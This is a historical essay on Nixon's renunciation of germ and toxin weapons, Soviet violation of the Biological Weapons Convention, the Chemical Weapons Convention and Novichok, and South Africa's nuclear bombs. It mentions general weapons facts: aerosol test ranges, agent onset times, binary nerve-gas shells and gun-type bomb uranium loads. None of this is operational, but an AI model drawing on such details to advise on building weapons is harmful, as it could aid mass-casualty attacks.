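On 30 October Kissinger took the draft to a committee of senior officials. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy defending the Joint Chiefs' position almost alone. Vannoy said germs would be highly effective against civilians. He imagined attacking an island with an incapacitating germ that would, within two to four days, cause a high fever lasting a week or more. When Kissinger asked whether it might kill people who were already weak, Vannoy acknowledged that some would die, possibly including children and the elderly.

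Vannoy's best argument was that if the two superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet germ arsenal with nothing to match it. This was a fair objection to a policy that relied on nuclear weapons as a substitute for biological ones, but neither country was about to give up enough nuclear weapons for it to matter.

Nobody at the meeting knew much about the Soviet program. The CIA's representative said that the agency had no information on Soviet plans and that what it did know was ambiguous at best. This uncertainty, which usually helps those who want to keep a weapon, made little difference because American biological weapons would be a poor response even to a Soviet biological attack.

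Kissinger told the group to sort the eleven issues in its draft paper into biological weapons, chemical weapons, and the treatment of tear gas and herbicides under the Geneva Protocol. He also asked for a clearer line between offensive and defensive research. The paper he sent to Nixon on 17 November offered four choices on biological weapons: keep everything, keep only the incapacitating weapons, keep research for both offense and defense, or keep research for defense only. Kissinger recommended the last option and noted that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported it.

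Separating biological from chemical weapons made the paper easier to read, and it also changed the politics. Anyone who valued nerve gas had a reason to defend anthrax as long as the question was whether to give up "CBW" as a whole, but hardly anyone had a reason to defend biological weapons considered separately.

Laird telephoned Kissinger that evening. Biological research could win support, he said, but "biological warfare cannot be supported by anyone".

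The full NSC met the next afternoon, 18 November. Wheeler opened for the Joint Chiefs by arguing that the program was cheap, that the United States could not verify what its enemies had, and that being unable to respond would be a catastrophe. He warned that if Pine Bluff closed, reopening it would take two to three years. But he also said the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional or nuclear response, which left little use for biological weapons.

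DuBridge then questioned whether biological weapons had any value for retaliation. Wheeler soon gave way, saying, "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW," and asked for a minimal defensive research program. Laird, who had not yet spoken, said that germs had no deterrent value and that the United States should renounce them. Secretary of State William Rogers observed that there was not much disagreement, and nobody contradicted him.

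The Joint Chiefs gave in so easily partly because they had little to lose. Wheeler put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year, most of it for research and testing. The army had stopped replacing decayed stocks during the review, and Kissinger had remarked in October that the military's lack of interest in germs was already tacit arms control. In Sweden, the armed forces lost interest in the atomic bomb when it began to compete with equipment they wanted more. The American biological program was too small to threaten anyone's budget, but its small size also meant that it had few supporters.

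### What Nixon wanted

Nixon said little at the meeting about the military value of biological weapons. He called the subject difficult and unpleasant, complained that the paper was not a good one, and returned several times to how the policy would be presented to the public. "The public relations aspect is very important," he said. He asked for a positive public statement that would show the right kind of leadership while keeping national security in mind. He also agreed with Laird that chemical and biological weapons had to be separated.

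Nixon's military reasons have to be inferred from what he read. Kissinger had told him he needed to read only his talking points and the options paper. The paper's main arguments for giving up the weapons were that nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack, that germs were hard to control and uncertain in effect, and that using them first could lead to escalation. Nixon accepted the recommendation, and the minutes don't record him questioning these arguments.

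The wish to protect chemical weapons is better documented. Laird told the meeting that opponents of biological warfare also opposed chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence, and that the country was close to losing its chemical capability. Mauroni reads the meeting as an attempt to keep and modernize chemical weapons while eliminating biological ones. He thinks it largely failed because Congress and others kept treating the two as one subject.

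The decision also helped Nixon's image. Wampler cites the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, which records that Nixon wanted Kissinger to tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this, because he lacked the confidence of the public and of world leaders. Nixon thought it would give the liberals on his staff something to think about.

Historians often add another motive: a country with thousands of nuclear weapons had no interest in showing others a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The reasoning is sound. At the October meeting everyone agreed that a country could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones, and the NSC staff believed that virtually any industrial nation could make them. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". But Kissinger did not list this among the arguments on germs in his paper for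 Nixon, and the minutes of 18 November do not show anyone raising it. It may have influenced the people who prepared the decision, but there is little evidence that it influenced Nixon.

### Germs that worked

The official case had a weak point, because the weapons worked well. Tucker describes Shady Grove, a series of 20 night tests over the Pacific in 1964. In each test, a jet released a cloud of infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys, which lay in a line stretching as far as 100 miles away. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long traveled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, so an attack on that scale could cover a city.

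Nixon told the public that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons demonstrably false. The trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions, and none of the diseases in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic. He suggests that Nixon was sending other countries a misleading message that germ weapons were not worth the effort.

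It is less clear that anyone set out to mislead. In October Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe might spread to the East. Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared. According to the minutes, nobody told Kissinger that the American agents weren't contagious. At the November meeting DuBridge said he did not know how the germs would spread and was unsure about epidemics. Vincent McRae of the White House science office had said there was little data even for the island attack. Either these men did not know about the Pacific trials, or they did not think tests on monkeys aboard tugboats were enough to show what would happen to people in a war.

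The private case against the weapons also fits the trial results better than the public one. The NSC staff wrote that a small amount of germs could infect hundreds of square miles. They objected that a weapon that kills a city's population after two weeks adds little for a country that can destroy the city in half an hour. For a state without nuclear weapons, the same trials would have been a reason to build germ weapons. If calling the weapons "useless" was meant as a message to other states, the claim was true for the United States but much less true for the states most likely to be tempted to build them.

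### The toxin test

Military advice and public opinion agreed on germ weapons, so it is hard to say how much either mattered. The case of toxins comes closer to showing their separate influence. A toxin is a poison, so it cannot reproduce or spread from person to person, but in 1969 the only practical way to make one in quantity was to grow the organism that produced it. Nixon's November announcement left open whether toxins counted as biological weapons, which he had renounced, or as chemical weapons, which he had kept for retaliation. *The New York Times* soon reported that the agencies disagreed on the question.

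Most of the experts called toxins chemicals. A State Department officer cited reports by the UN secretary-general and the World Health Organization that defined them this way, and DuBridge agreed because toxins, unlike biological agents, do not reproduce. If Nixon had followed this definition, he could have kept toxins without breaking his word.

The military case for toxins was also better than the case for germs, chiefly because they acted within hours.

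| Weapon | Time to take effect | Protection | American stock | Nixon's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germs | Days, perhaps two weeks | Mask | Pounds of lethal agents, including 220 of anthrax | Gave them up, November 1969 |
| Toxins | About one to six hours | Mask; an inoculation against botulinum | 23,000 botulinum cartridges, a few hundred pounds of enterotoxin | Gave them up, February 1970 |
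| Lethal chemicals | Almost at once for nerve gas | Mask and protective suit | About 30,000 tons, nearly half of it mustard gas | Kept them for retaliation |

The case for toxins was better, but far from strong. When Kissinger's committee discussed them on 29 January 1970, Vannoy said that a small amount could cover a larger area than other chemicals. McRae answered that toxins broke down in sunlight and that masks gave good protection. He considered botulinum a poor weapon because inoculation let troops withstand a dose about 100,000 times larger. Kissinger reasoned that the United States had already promised not to use chemical weapons first, and that toxins would be a bad way to retaliate because an enemy who had used them first would be wearing masks. McRae agreed. The most promising toxin was shellfish poison, but nobody knew how to produce it in bulk.

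The committee considered three policies: making and storing toxins produced by any method, making and storing only toxins that chemists could synthesize without growing bacteria, or doing only defensive research. The Joint Chiefs and Laird's office both took positions that would have allowed the United States to return to toxin weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted the right to use either production method, while Laird's office wanted to continue research into synthesizing toxins, which American chemists could not yet do.

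Nixon rejected both. On 14 February, the White House announced that the United States would give up toxins. Six days later, National Security Decision Memorandum 44 (NSDM 44) ruled out producing them as weapons by any method, storing them, or using them even in retaliation, leaving only research for defense.

Concern about how the policy would look probably tipped the decision. The committee had asked for a draft public justification of each option, to be cleared with the government's information agency. DuBridge had warned in December that the world had to keep believing in the November decision. Meselson circulated a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, while the question was open. If Nixon had allowed toxins made by any method, the government would have had to keep growing dangerous bacteria to make weapons, three months after announcing that it had stopped. Allowing only synthetic toxins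 would have avoided this problem but would have been hard to explain to people who did not care how the poison was made, and even Kissinger had needed someone to explain the difference between a toxin and a nerve gas.

This is good evidence that public revulsion affected policy, though on a question where the military stakes were small. Nixon was giving up weapons that McRae thought poor and a synthetic method that did not yet exist. Public anger was at least as strong over nerve gas, tear gas and herbicides, which had caused the scandals, but Nixon kept all of them because the Pentagon wanted nerve gas for deterrence and was using the other two in Vietnam.

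The minutes contain very little moral argument. In October Kissinger asked whether the United States would refuse on moral grounds to use germs first, even if it could conceal the attack. Spiers said he could imagine circumstances in which it would use them, though he thought it would then be using nuclear weapons as well. Otherwise officials treated the belief that germ warfare is wrong as other people's opinion, and counted it among the political drawbacks. Tage Erlander had treated the Swedish campaign against the bomb in much the same way.

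### What the United States kept

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (NSDM 35, 1969) put the November decision into effect. It confined the biological program to research for defensive purposes, such as immunization and safety measures, but allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs where this was necessary to work out a defense. The Nixon Foundation's later claim that Nixon ended all research is wrong.

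The exception was a concession to the Joint Chiefs, who had argued throughout that nobody can defend against a weapon without knowing how it works. Vannoy had even said that the United States needed offensive weapons to test its defenses. Others tried to distinguish defensive research from offensive work. The CIA's representative suggested that defensive research would exclude preparation for mass production, and McRae suggested excluding engineering development. Under McRae's proposal, a laboratory could study how a disease infects people through the air but not develop a spray tank to deliver it.

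Vannoy said that the other side could not tell full research from defensive research without a fairly thorough inspection, and McRae agreed that it would be difficult. Spiers had pointed out in October that offensive research, even for defensive purposes, did not fit Britain's draft treaty. Nixon endorsed the draft's principles anyway, and it became the starting point for the Biological Weapons Convention.

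In July 1970 Laird told Nixon that he would destroy all the biological and toxin weapons and cut the research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million. The Pentagon no longer needed the army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick or the production plant at Pine Bluff, and it planned to hand them to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. In 1971 the Pine Bluff plant became a national center for research on poisons. Rebuilding the program would have taken years, so the United States had given up most of its capacity to produce the weapons as well as the weapons it had.

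The CIA, which had worked with Fort Detrick since 1952 on poisons for assassinations, kept a small stock in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. In 1975, a Senate committee investigating the agency obtained an inventory that included 100 grams of anthrax, as well as papers listing shellfish toxin. Its witnesses included Richard Helms, who had been CIA director in 1969 and had briefed Nixon at the 18 November meeting.

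## How the superpowers treated the bans on biological and chemical weapons

The CIA hid anthrax and shellfish toxin in a small breach of Nixon's orders. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972, then violated it by running the world's largest germ weapons program for about twenty years. Both superpowers later gave up chemical weapons under a treaty that required them to disarm together in front of inspectors, and both destroyed the stocks they declared. Comparing the two bans is a fairly good test of what inspections add, although the weapons and decades differ.

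### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons, many non-aligned countries agreed, and the 1970 talks produced no agreement. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet delegation dropped its demand and offered a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. In a memorandum on the draft, Kissinger told Nixon that Secretary of State William Rogers believed Moscow had moved from propaganda to serious negotiation. A White House staff paper published by the State Department attributed the change partly to a Soviet assumption that Washington would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not do until 1975. By August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted identical texts, and they signed the convention on 10 April 1972.

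The superpowers could agree so quickly on the Biological Weapons Convention because it required little of either of them. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, and nobody was going to check whether the Soviet Union complied. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the superpowers removed two provisions of the British draft, a ban on research and on-site verification. The verification provision covered only investigations by the UN secretary-general into complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The final treaty sends complaints to the Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto.

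The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors throughout the Cold War. American officials had little reason to insist on inspections, because their case against biological weapons did not depend on what the Soviets did.

The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but not building a factory to make them, a gap that Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had lobbied Kissinger in 1969, pointed out in an interview for PBS's *Plague War*. The Soviet Union built at least seven or eight standby plants. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

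### Biopreparat

In the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons program was well behind the American one and had produced little of note for years. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had overtaken the program, and that the military command considered closing it. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had protected Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. But around 1971 the leadership approved a huge expansion based on genetic engineering. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organization that answered to a directorate of the General Staff.

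Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a similar total of five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. The usual figure for staff is 60,000. Two congressmen used it in their opening statements at a 2014 hearing, published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Assessing the Biological Weapons Threat*, but neither gave a source.

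In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States voiced suspicions that the Soviet Union was violating the BWC, but the treaty gave it no right to visit the site, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the meat story plausible. A team led by Meselson traced the deaths to the plant only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

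Proof of the Soviet program came from people who had left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, reached the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and promised to end the program.

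In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but the plan failed. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who helped debrief Pasechnik, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in 2014 that the Americans had accepted at the first talks in 1990 that visits should be reciprocal. Russian negotiators then asked to see American commercial and military sites that they knew would stay closed to them, and used the refusals to argue that the United States was the one hiding something. The talks had ended by 1996. When Leitenberg testified at the same hearing as Davis, no foreigner had ever visited the defense ministry's three main laboratories. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and maintains that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

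### Why Moscow cheated

Because the Soviet papers that record the decision are still secret, historians rely mostly on former Biopreparat staff. Those staff did not have the clearance to know what the leadership was thinking, so any explanation of the decision is partly guesswork.

Soviet officials may not have believed that Nixon had given up the weapons. Every former weapons scientist whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had heard at secret police briefings that the American program continued. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American germ laboratories, which were about to become cancer research centers, and complained that the visit was superficial. But the Soviet Union had already decided to expand its own program. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have known the truth, because they had access to the raw intelligence. Disbelief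 could explain why scientists and middle-ranking officers went along with the program, but it is a less convincing motive for the people at the top.

American intelligence may have encouraged Soviet disbelief that the United States had ended its germ program. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, described how double agents, among them the Soviet military intelligence general Dmitri Polyakov, passed Moscow false reports that a secret American program had survived Nixon's announcement. He asked whether the deception had been too clever. Leitenberg accepts that the operation took place and calls it "incomprehensibly foolish". The FBI and the army had been feeding Moscow false information about chemical and biological research since 1965. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that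 year.

Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to the end of 1971, which fits the timing of the deception. In their joint history of the program, he and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work (quoted in the Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Leitenberg adds that the Central Committee papers he has seen never mention it, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission proves little. The leadership had already ordered preparations for chemical and biological warfare in August 1967, in response to an American program that still existed at the time, and this is a better objection. The false reports probably helped people who already wanted to expand the program.

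The chief advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. He saw Soviet biology falling behind the West and knew that the leadership funded weapons more readily than medicine. He reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be invented, but several of Ovchinnikov's former colleagues said that germ weapons did not interest him personally. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military program since the 1950s and needed an argument against the officers who wanted to close it. Smirnov could argue that the Americans would use genetic engineering if the Soviets did not.

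Hardly anyone in the Soviet government was in a position to object to the germ weapons program, and very few officials knew it existed. Leonid Brezhnev left military questions to the defense ministry, and military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength. In Washington, Kissinger's review had forced the Joint Chiefs to defend germ weapons in front of diplomats and scientists, and they could not do it. Smirnov never had to defend the Soviet program in that kind of meeting. Meselson acknowledges that nobody knows what the Soviets were thinking, but he leans toward a similar explanation, that a small part of the government may have run the program without much review from above, as he says the American army did for fifteen years.

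The military case for the expansion looks weak. Former scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the weapons might have been meant for use against American survivors of a nuclear war, or against China, whose large population worried Soviet planners. But the delivery systems could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, and in 1990 the stockpile still held only ordinary strains, not the engineered ones. Institutional interest explains the expansion better than strategy does.

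The treaty may have made cheating more attractive. Zilinskas lists six reasons for the decision, including the good chance of keeping the program secret, which would allow the weapon to take an enemy by surprise. Surprise was a greater advantage once the other side had disarmed, and regular inspections would have threatened it.

### Why Washington did not go back

The United States never revived its biological weapons program, even after Pasechnik had removed most of the doubt that the Soviet Union had one. It had judged in 1969 that biological weapons would be a poor response even to a biological attack, and discovering the Soviet program did not change that judgment. By late 1989 the Soviet Union was in deep trouble, and pressing Gorbachev in private was cheaper than starting an arms race.

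Inattention helped too. Davis coined the term "nuclear blindness" for the years from 1972 to 1989, when he says almost no Western official could take a non-nuclear threat seriously.

The writer Ed Regis has called Nixon's decision naive and "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviets cheated. Jonathan Tucker, reviewing Regis's book for Issues in Science and Technology, found this too harsh and argued that many more states would have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept its own, though nobody can test that claim. But Regis assumes that Nixon was trading American weapons for Soviet ones, and the records of 1969 show no such bargain. Meselson's reason for holding to the decision, whatever Moscow did, is that a United States with its own germ weapons would be in no position to press other countries to give up theirs.

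### Chemical weapons

Nixon had kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and the American stockpile was aging. The army wanted to replace it with binary shells, which are safer to store and move because they hold two less dangerous chemicals in separate containers. The chemicals mix in flight to form nerve gas. Congress resisted for years. In 1983 Vice President George Bush twice broke a tied Senate vote in favor of the new weapons. Production began in December 1987 and stopped in 1990.

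Soviet officers thought about chemical weapons much as American officers thought about biological weapons. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff whom Zilinskas quotes, called them a secondary means of war that had lost their significance once nuclear weapons arrived. But he also said that the Soviet Union could not concede superiority to the United States in this field, and it matched every American system. American leaders overrated the danger. Harold Brown, defense secretary from 1977 to 1981, expected the Soviets to use chemical weapons even if NATO did not. Each side kept a weapon it did not greatly value because the other side had it. This gave them a good reason to disarm together, and it explains why neither government gave up chemical weapons unilaterally, as Nixon had done with biological weapons.

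Gorbachev announced in April 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, and that summer his government accepted short-notice inspections in principle. Supporters of the binary shells, which Congress had approved by then, could claim that the threat of new American weapons had brought this about, though Gorbachev was also making concessions on other arms. On 1 June 1990 he and Bush, now president, signed an agreement to end production and cut each stockpile to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002, with inspectors from the other side present. It never formally took effect, because a global treaty superseded it. In May 1991 Bush promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation once that treaty was in force.

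The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It differs from the BWC on nearly every point that the Soviet program had exploited.

| | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stocks | Members destroy or convert them within nine months; nobody checks | Members declare them and destroy them while inspectors watch |
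| Production plants | No mention | Members declare them, then destroy or convert them |
| Civilian industry | No inspections | Routine inspections of plants that handle certain chemicals |
| Suspected cheating | Complaint to the Security Council | Any member can demand an inspection at short notice |
| Inspectorate | None | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague |

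Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and finished destroying them in September 2017. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes and finished in July 2023. Both countries missed their deadlines by years, but inspectors monitored the destruction throughout.

Inspections do not explain the whole difference between the two bans. The Cold War was ending when governments wrote the chemical treaty, and tens of thousands of tonnes of nerve gas and mustard gas are hard to hide. Gorbachev's conduct in 1990 is better evidence of the effect of inspections, because the leader and the period were the same for both kinds of weapon. In the same months that he agreed to let Americans count his chemical weapons, he was denying to Bush that he had a biological program. The comparison is still imperfect, because chemical stockpiles were legal and Gorbachev could declare them without embarrassment,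 while admitting to the biological program meant admitting that the Soviet Union had violated the ban. A state that has cheated for years has an extra reason to keep inspectors out, which suggests that inspections work best if they are in place from the start.

### Small quantities

Russia did not declare a family of nerve agents now known as Novichok when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Soviet chemists had secretly developed these new agents from the 1970s, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the program, revealed the program in 1992.

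In March 2018 someone smeared Novichok on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain and was living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Putin must have authorized the attack on Skripal. In August 2020 a Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

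The OPCW's laboratories confirmed what the poison was in both cases, and in 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. But inspectors who watch the destruction of declared stocks will not find a few grams of poison in an undeclared laboratory. In the convention's first 25 years, no member used its right to demand a short-notice inspection.

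Chemicals have also returned to the battlefield. In May 2024 the US State Department determined that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Later that year the OPCW found tear gas in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front. The convention bans the use of tear gas as a method of warfare, which American officials had tried to keep legal during the Vietnam War.

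The State Department has assessed since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program. Russia denies this and accuses the United States of running one in Ukraine. In November 2022, Russia took that accusation to the Security Council under the BWC's complaints procedure. Only China voted with Russia to open an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

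Governments spent most of the 1990s trying to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Administrations of both parties have since argued that inspections would not work for biology, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Amy Smithson, a biological weapons specialist, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that scientists from the American drug industry had surprised her by disagreeing. They designed a system stricter than the rejected draft and thought companies could accept it. Smithson also pointed to Iraq, where UN inspectors made progress in the 1990s although American intelligence had failed to identify Al Hakam, the country's main germ weapons plant. But Iraq had just lost a war and could not easily refuse inspections. Dando and Whitby (2025) expect that an effective BWC will need declarations,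 visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but they see little chance of this happening soon.

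## South Africa dismantles its nuclear arsenal, 1989–1993

South Africa's white minority government built six nuclear bombs during the last years of apartheid, the system of racial separation it had enforced since 1948, and secretly dismantled them as it prepared to give up power. The superpowers, by contrast, destroyed their declared chemical weapons while inspectors watched. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1991 but did not admit until March 1993 that it had ever had the bombs.

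### Six bombs from one small plant

South Africa has a great deal of uranium, which it sold to the United States and Britain from 1950. In return for its cooperation, the United States gave it a research reactor, Safari-1, and trained its scientists. In the 1960s its Atomic Energy Board secretly developed a way to enrich uranium, or raise the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Engineers mixed uranium hexafluoride gas with hydrogen and spun the mixture through fixed tubes, which separated the heavier uranium from the lighter. They built a pilot plant, the Y-plant, beside the Pelindaba research center. The site's name, Valindaba, means "we don't talk about this" in Sotho, according to Pauly's chapter on South Africa, *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*.

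The whole plant began running in March 1977 and yielded its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. In August 1979 the two gases reacted with each other inside the plant, which then produced no more weapons material until July 1981. The plant's output limited the program to less than one bomb a year.

The program began as research into "peaceful nuclear explosives" for mining and construction, which the United States was then promoting. The minister of mines approved the research in 1971, and in 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved the development of a device and a test site. Accounts differ on when this became a weapons program. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974 in his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993). Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, wrote that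 the purpose stayed officially peaceful until about 1977. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) reports that officials of Armscor, the state arms company, gave the date as October 1978.

The disagreement is largely about what to call the work, because the board's engineers worked on the same kind of device throughout. The earliest date fits events best. In 1974 a coup in Portugal led to the end of its African empire. Within two years, Soviet-backed governments ruled Angola and Mozambique, and Cuban troops were fighting in Angola. The United States had secretly encouraged South Africa to intervene in Angola, then withdrew its support when the operation became public.

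The bombs were gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. This design wastes uranium, but engineers can trust it without a full test. By NTI's figures, each bomb held 50 to 60 kilograms of uranium and would have yielded 10 to 18 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. The first device with a uranium core, assembled in November 1979, was fit only for an underground demonstration. Armscor later judged that it might fail to explode when intended or might explode by accident. The first bomb an aircraft could carry followed in 1982. By 1989 South Africa had six devices, plus the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh.

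### A bomb to bring the Americans

South African planners assumed that using a nuclear weapon would bring massive international retaliation. They wanted the bombs chiefly to make the United States defend South Africa. Stumpf describes a three-phase strategy approved in April 1978. The government would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If Soviet or Cuban forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States and perhaps others. If they still did not intervene, it would announce the bomb or set one off underground.

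P. W. Botha, who led South Africa from 1978 to 1989, said, "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running."

The plan may have been sketchier than Stumpf suggests. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews with the people involved. Citing Liberman, Babbage (2004) reports in *White Elephants* that Andre Buys, the manager of the bomb plant, set up a strategy group in 1983 because he found that nobody had worked out a proper strategy. The government approved the group's strategy in 1986 or 1987. The new strategy added two final steps, a nuclear explosion over the ocean 1,000 kilometers to the south and then a threat to use the bombs on the battlefield. This account and the 1978 date can both be right if the 1978 document was an outline.

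South Africa never went beyond the first phase, but that phase gave it a reason to stay out of the NPT. In May 1981 the foreign minister, Pik Botha (no relation), told President Ronald Reagan that signing would end speculation about a South African bomb, and that this speculation was a valuable deterrent. Reagan said he had not thought of that.

### Punishment with or without the bomb

Engineers had dug two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert, hundreds of feet deep, while pretending to drill for water. Local farmers knew there was no water there and called them "the atom shafts". In August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that Soviet satellites had found a test site that was nearly ready. The American ambassador warned Pik Botha of "the most serious consequences" and hinted at action in the UN Security Council. France threatened to withhold fuel from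 Koeberg, South Africa's planned nuclear power station. Botha demanded proof, and the Americans showed him photographs.

Carter wanted to stop the test and did not insist on a confession. He wrote on a memorandum that the South Africans could lie about their plans to save face. Vorster abandoned the site, and his government pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives. The concession was small because the plant had not yet made any uranium for weapons, so the first test would have used a harmless core of depleted uranium.

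Pauly counts the episode as a short-lived success that backfired. On 31 August the South African embassy in Washington reported that American policy toward white-ruled southern Africa had "developed a momentum of its own" and that even a change of heart by Carter could hardly slow it. If punishment was coming anyway, South Africa would gain nothing by giving up the bomb. Buys later described the choice in those terms: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." In July 1979 P. W. Botha approved a plan for seven weapons.

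Events over the next few years made the embassy's forecast look right. The IAEA's board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt under a resolution that condemned apartheid, and in November 1977 the UN imposed a mandatory arms embargo. In 1978 the US Congress banned nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their facilities to inspectors, and applied the ban to existing contracts. The United States then refused to release South African uranium that it had enriched for Koeberg, but still demanded payment for the enrichment. Koeberg and Safari-1 were already under IAEA safeguards, so South African officials could reasonably doubt that accepting more inspections would make other countries treat them better. Stumpf recalls the government concluding that joining the NPT would be worthless without political reform at home.

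Reagan came closest to separating the nuclear issue from apartheid. At the 1981 meeting he signaled that he would not press for majority rule, but he also stopped pressing South Africa to sign the NPT. He helped it get fuel for Koeberg in return for a promise to consult Washington before any nuclear test. As a result, nobody found out whether South Africa would have signed the treaty in exchange for relief while keeping apartheid.

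By 1985 foreign banks were calling in their loans, and the US Congress was close to passing broad sanctions. On 3 September that year, ministers met with the heads of the nuclear program to review the program. They kept the limit of seven bombs and dropped plans to make plutonium. They also decided to expand the bomb-making facilities at a cost of 36 million rand and to stall on inspections. Stumpf later said the limit was possibly the first sign of a turnaround. Pauly reads the meeting as defiance, a view supported by the program's annual budget, which at least doubled during the decade.

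In 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over Reagan's veto. The act listed its ban on nuclear trade among the measures meant to undermine apartheid. That same year Pik Botha hinted that South Africa might join the NPT with serious reservations. Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for nuclear affairs, rejected any conditions and told him that relief from the wider sanctions would depend on political reform.

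South Africa was also negotiating with the IAEA about inspections of a second, larger enrichment plant. The cabinet committee in charge of the bomb had secretly decided to drag out these talks as long as possible. In February 1987 the government called them off, blaming sanctions. The agency's board then voted 22 to 12 to suspend South Africa's membership, and in September P. W. Botha announced he was ready to negotiate about the NPT. The next day the American and Soviet delegations cited his statement as a reason not to expel the country. In this case Botha made a concession, though only a verbal one, because the threat was tied to a single demand and he could see how to escape it.

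Pauly's explanation, that South African leaders resisted because they expected no relief, fits these decisions well. His evidence from Buys and Stumpf is weaker because they were looking back on a bomb they had helped to build and had reason to blame foreigners for it. The embassy's cable is better evidence because diplomats wrote it during the crisis. But separating the demands might not have been enough. In a 1981 memorandum quoted in Pabian's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995), the foreign ministry told Washington that signing the NPT would set the minds of South Africa's "would-be attackers at rest". Once the first bombs existed, signing would also have let in inspectors who were likely to find them.

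### De Klerk's order

P. W. Botha had a stroke in January 1989, and de Klerk succeeded him as president that September. De Klerk belonged to the same National Party and had a reputation as a conservative. Within weeks he told a small group of ministers and officials that he would release Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned leader of the African National Congress (ANC), and make the country fully democratic. He also said South Africa would dismantle its bombs and join the NPT. Stumpf, who was there, remembers the group debating how to take these steps, but not whether to take them.

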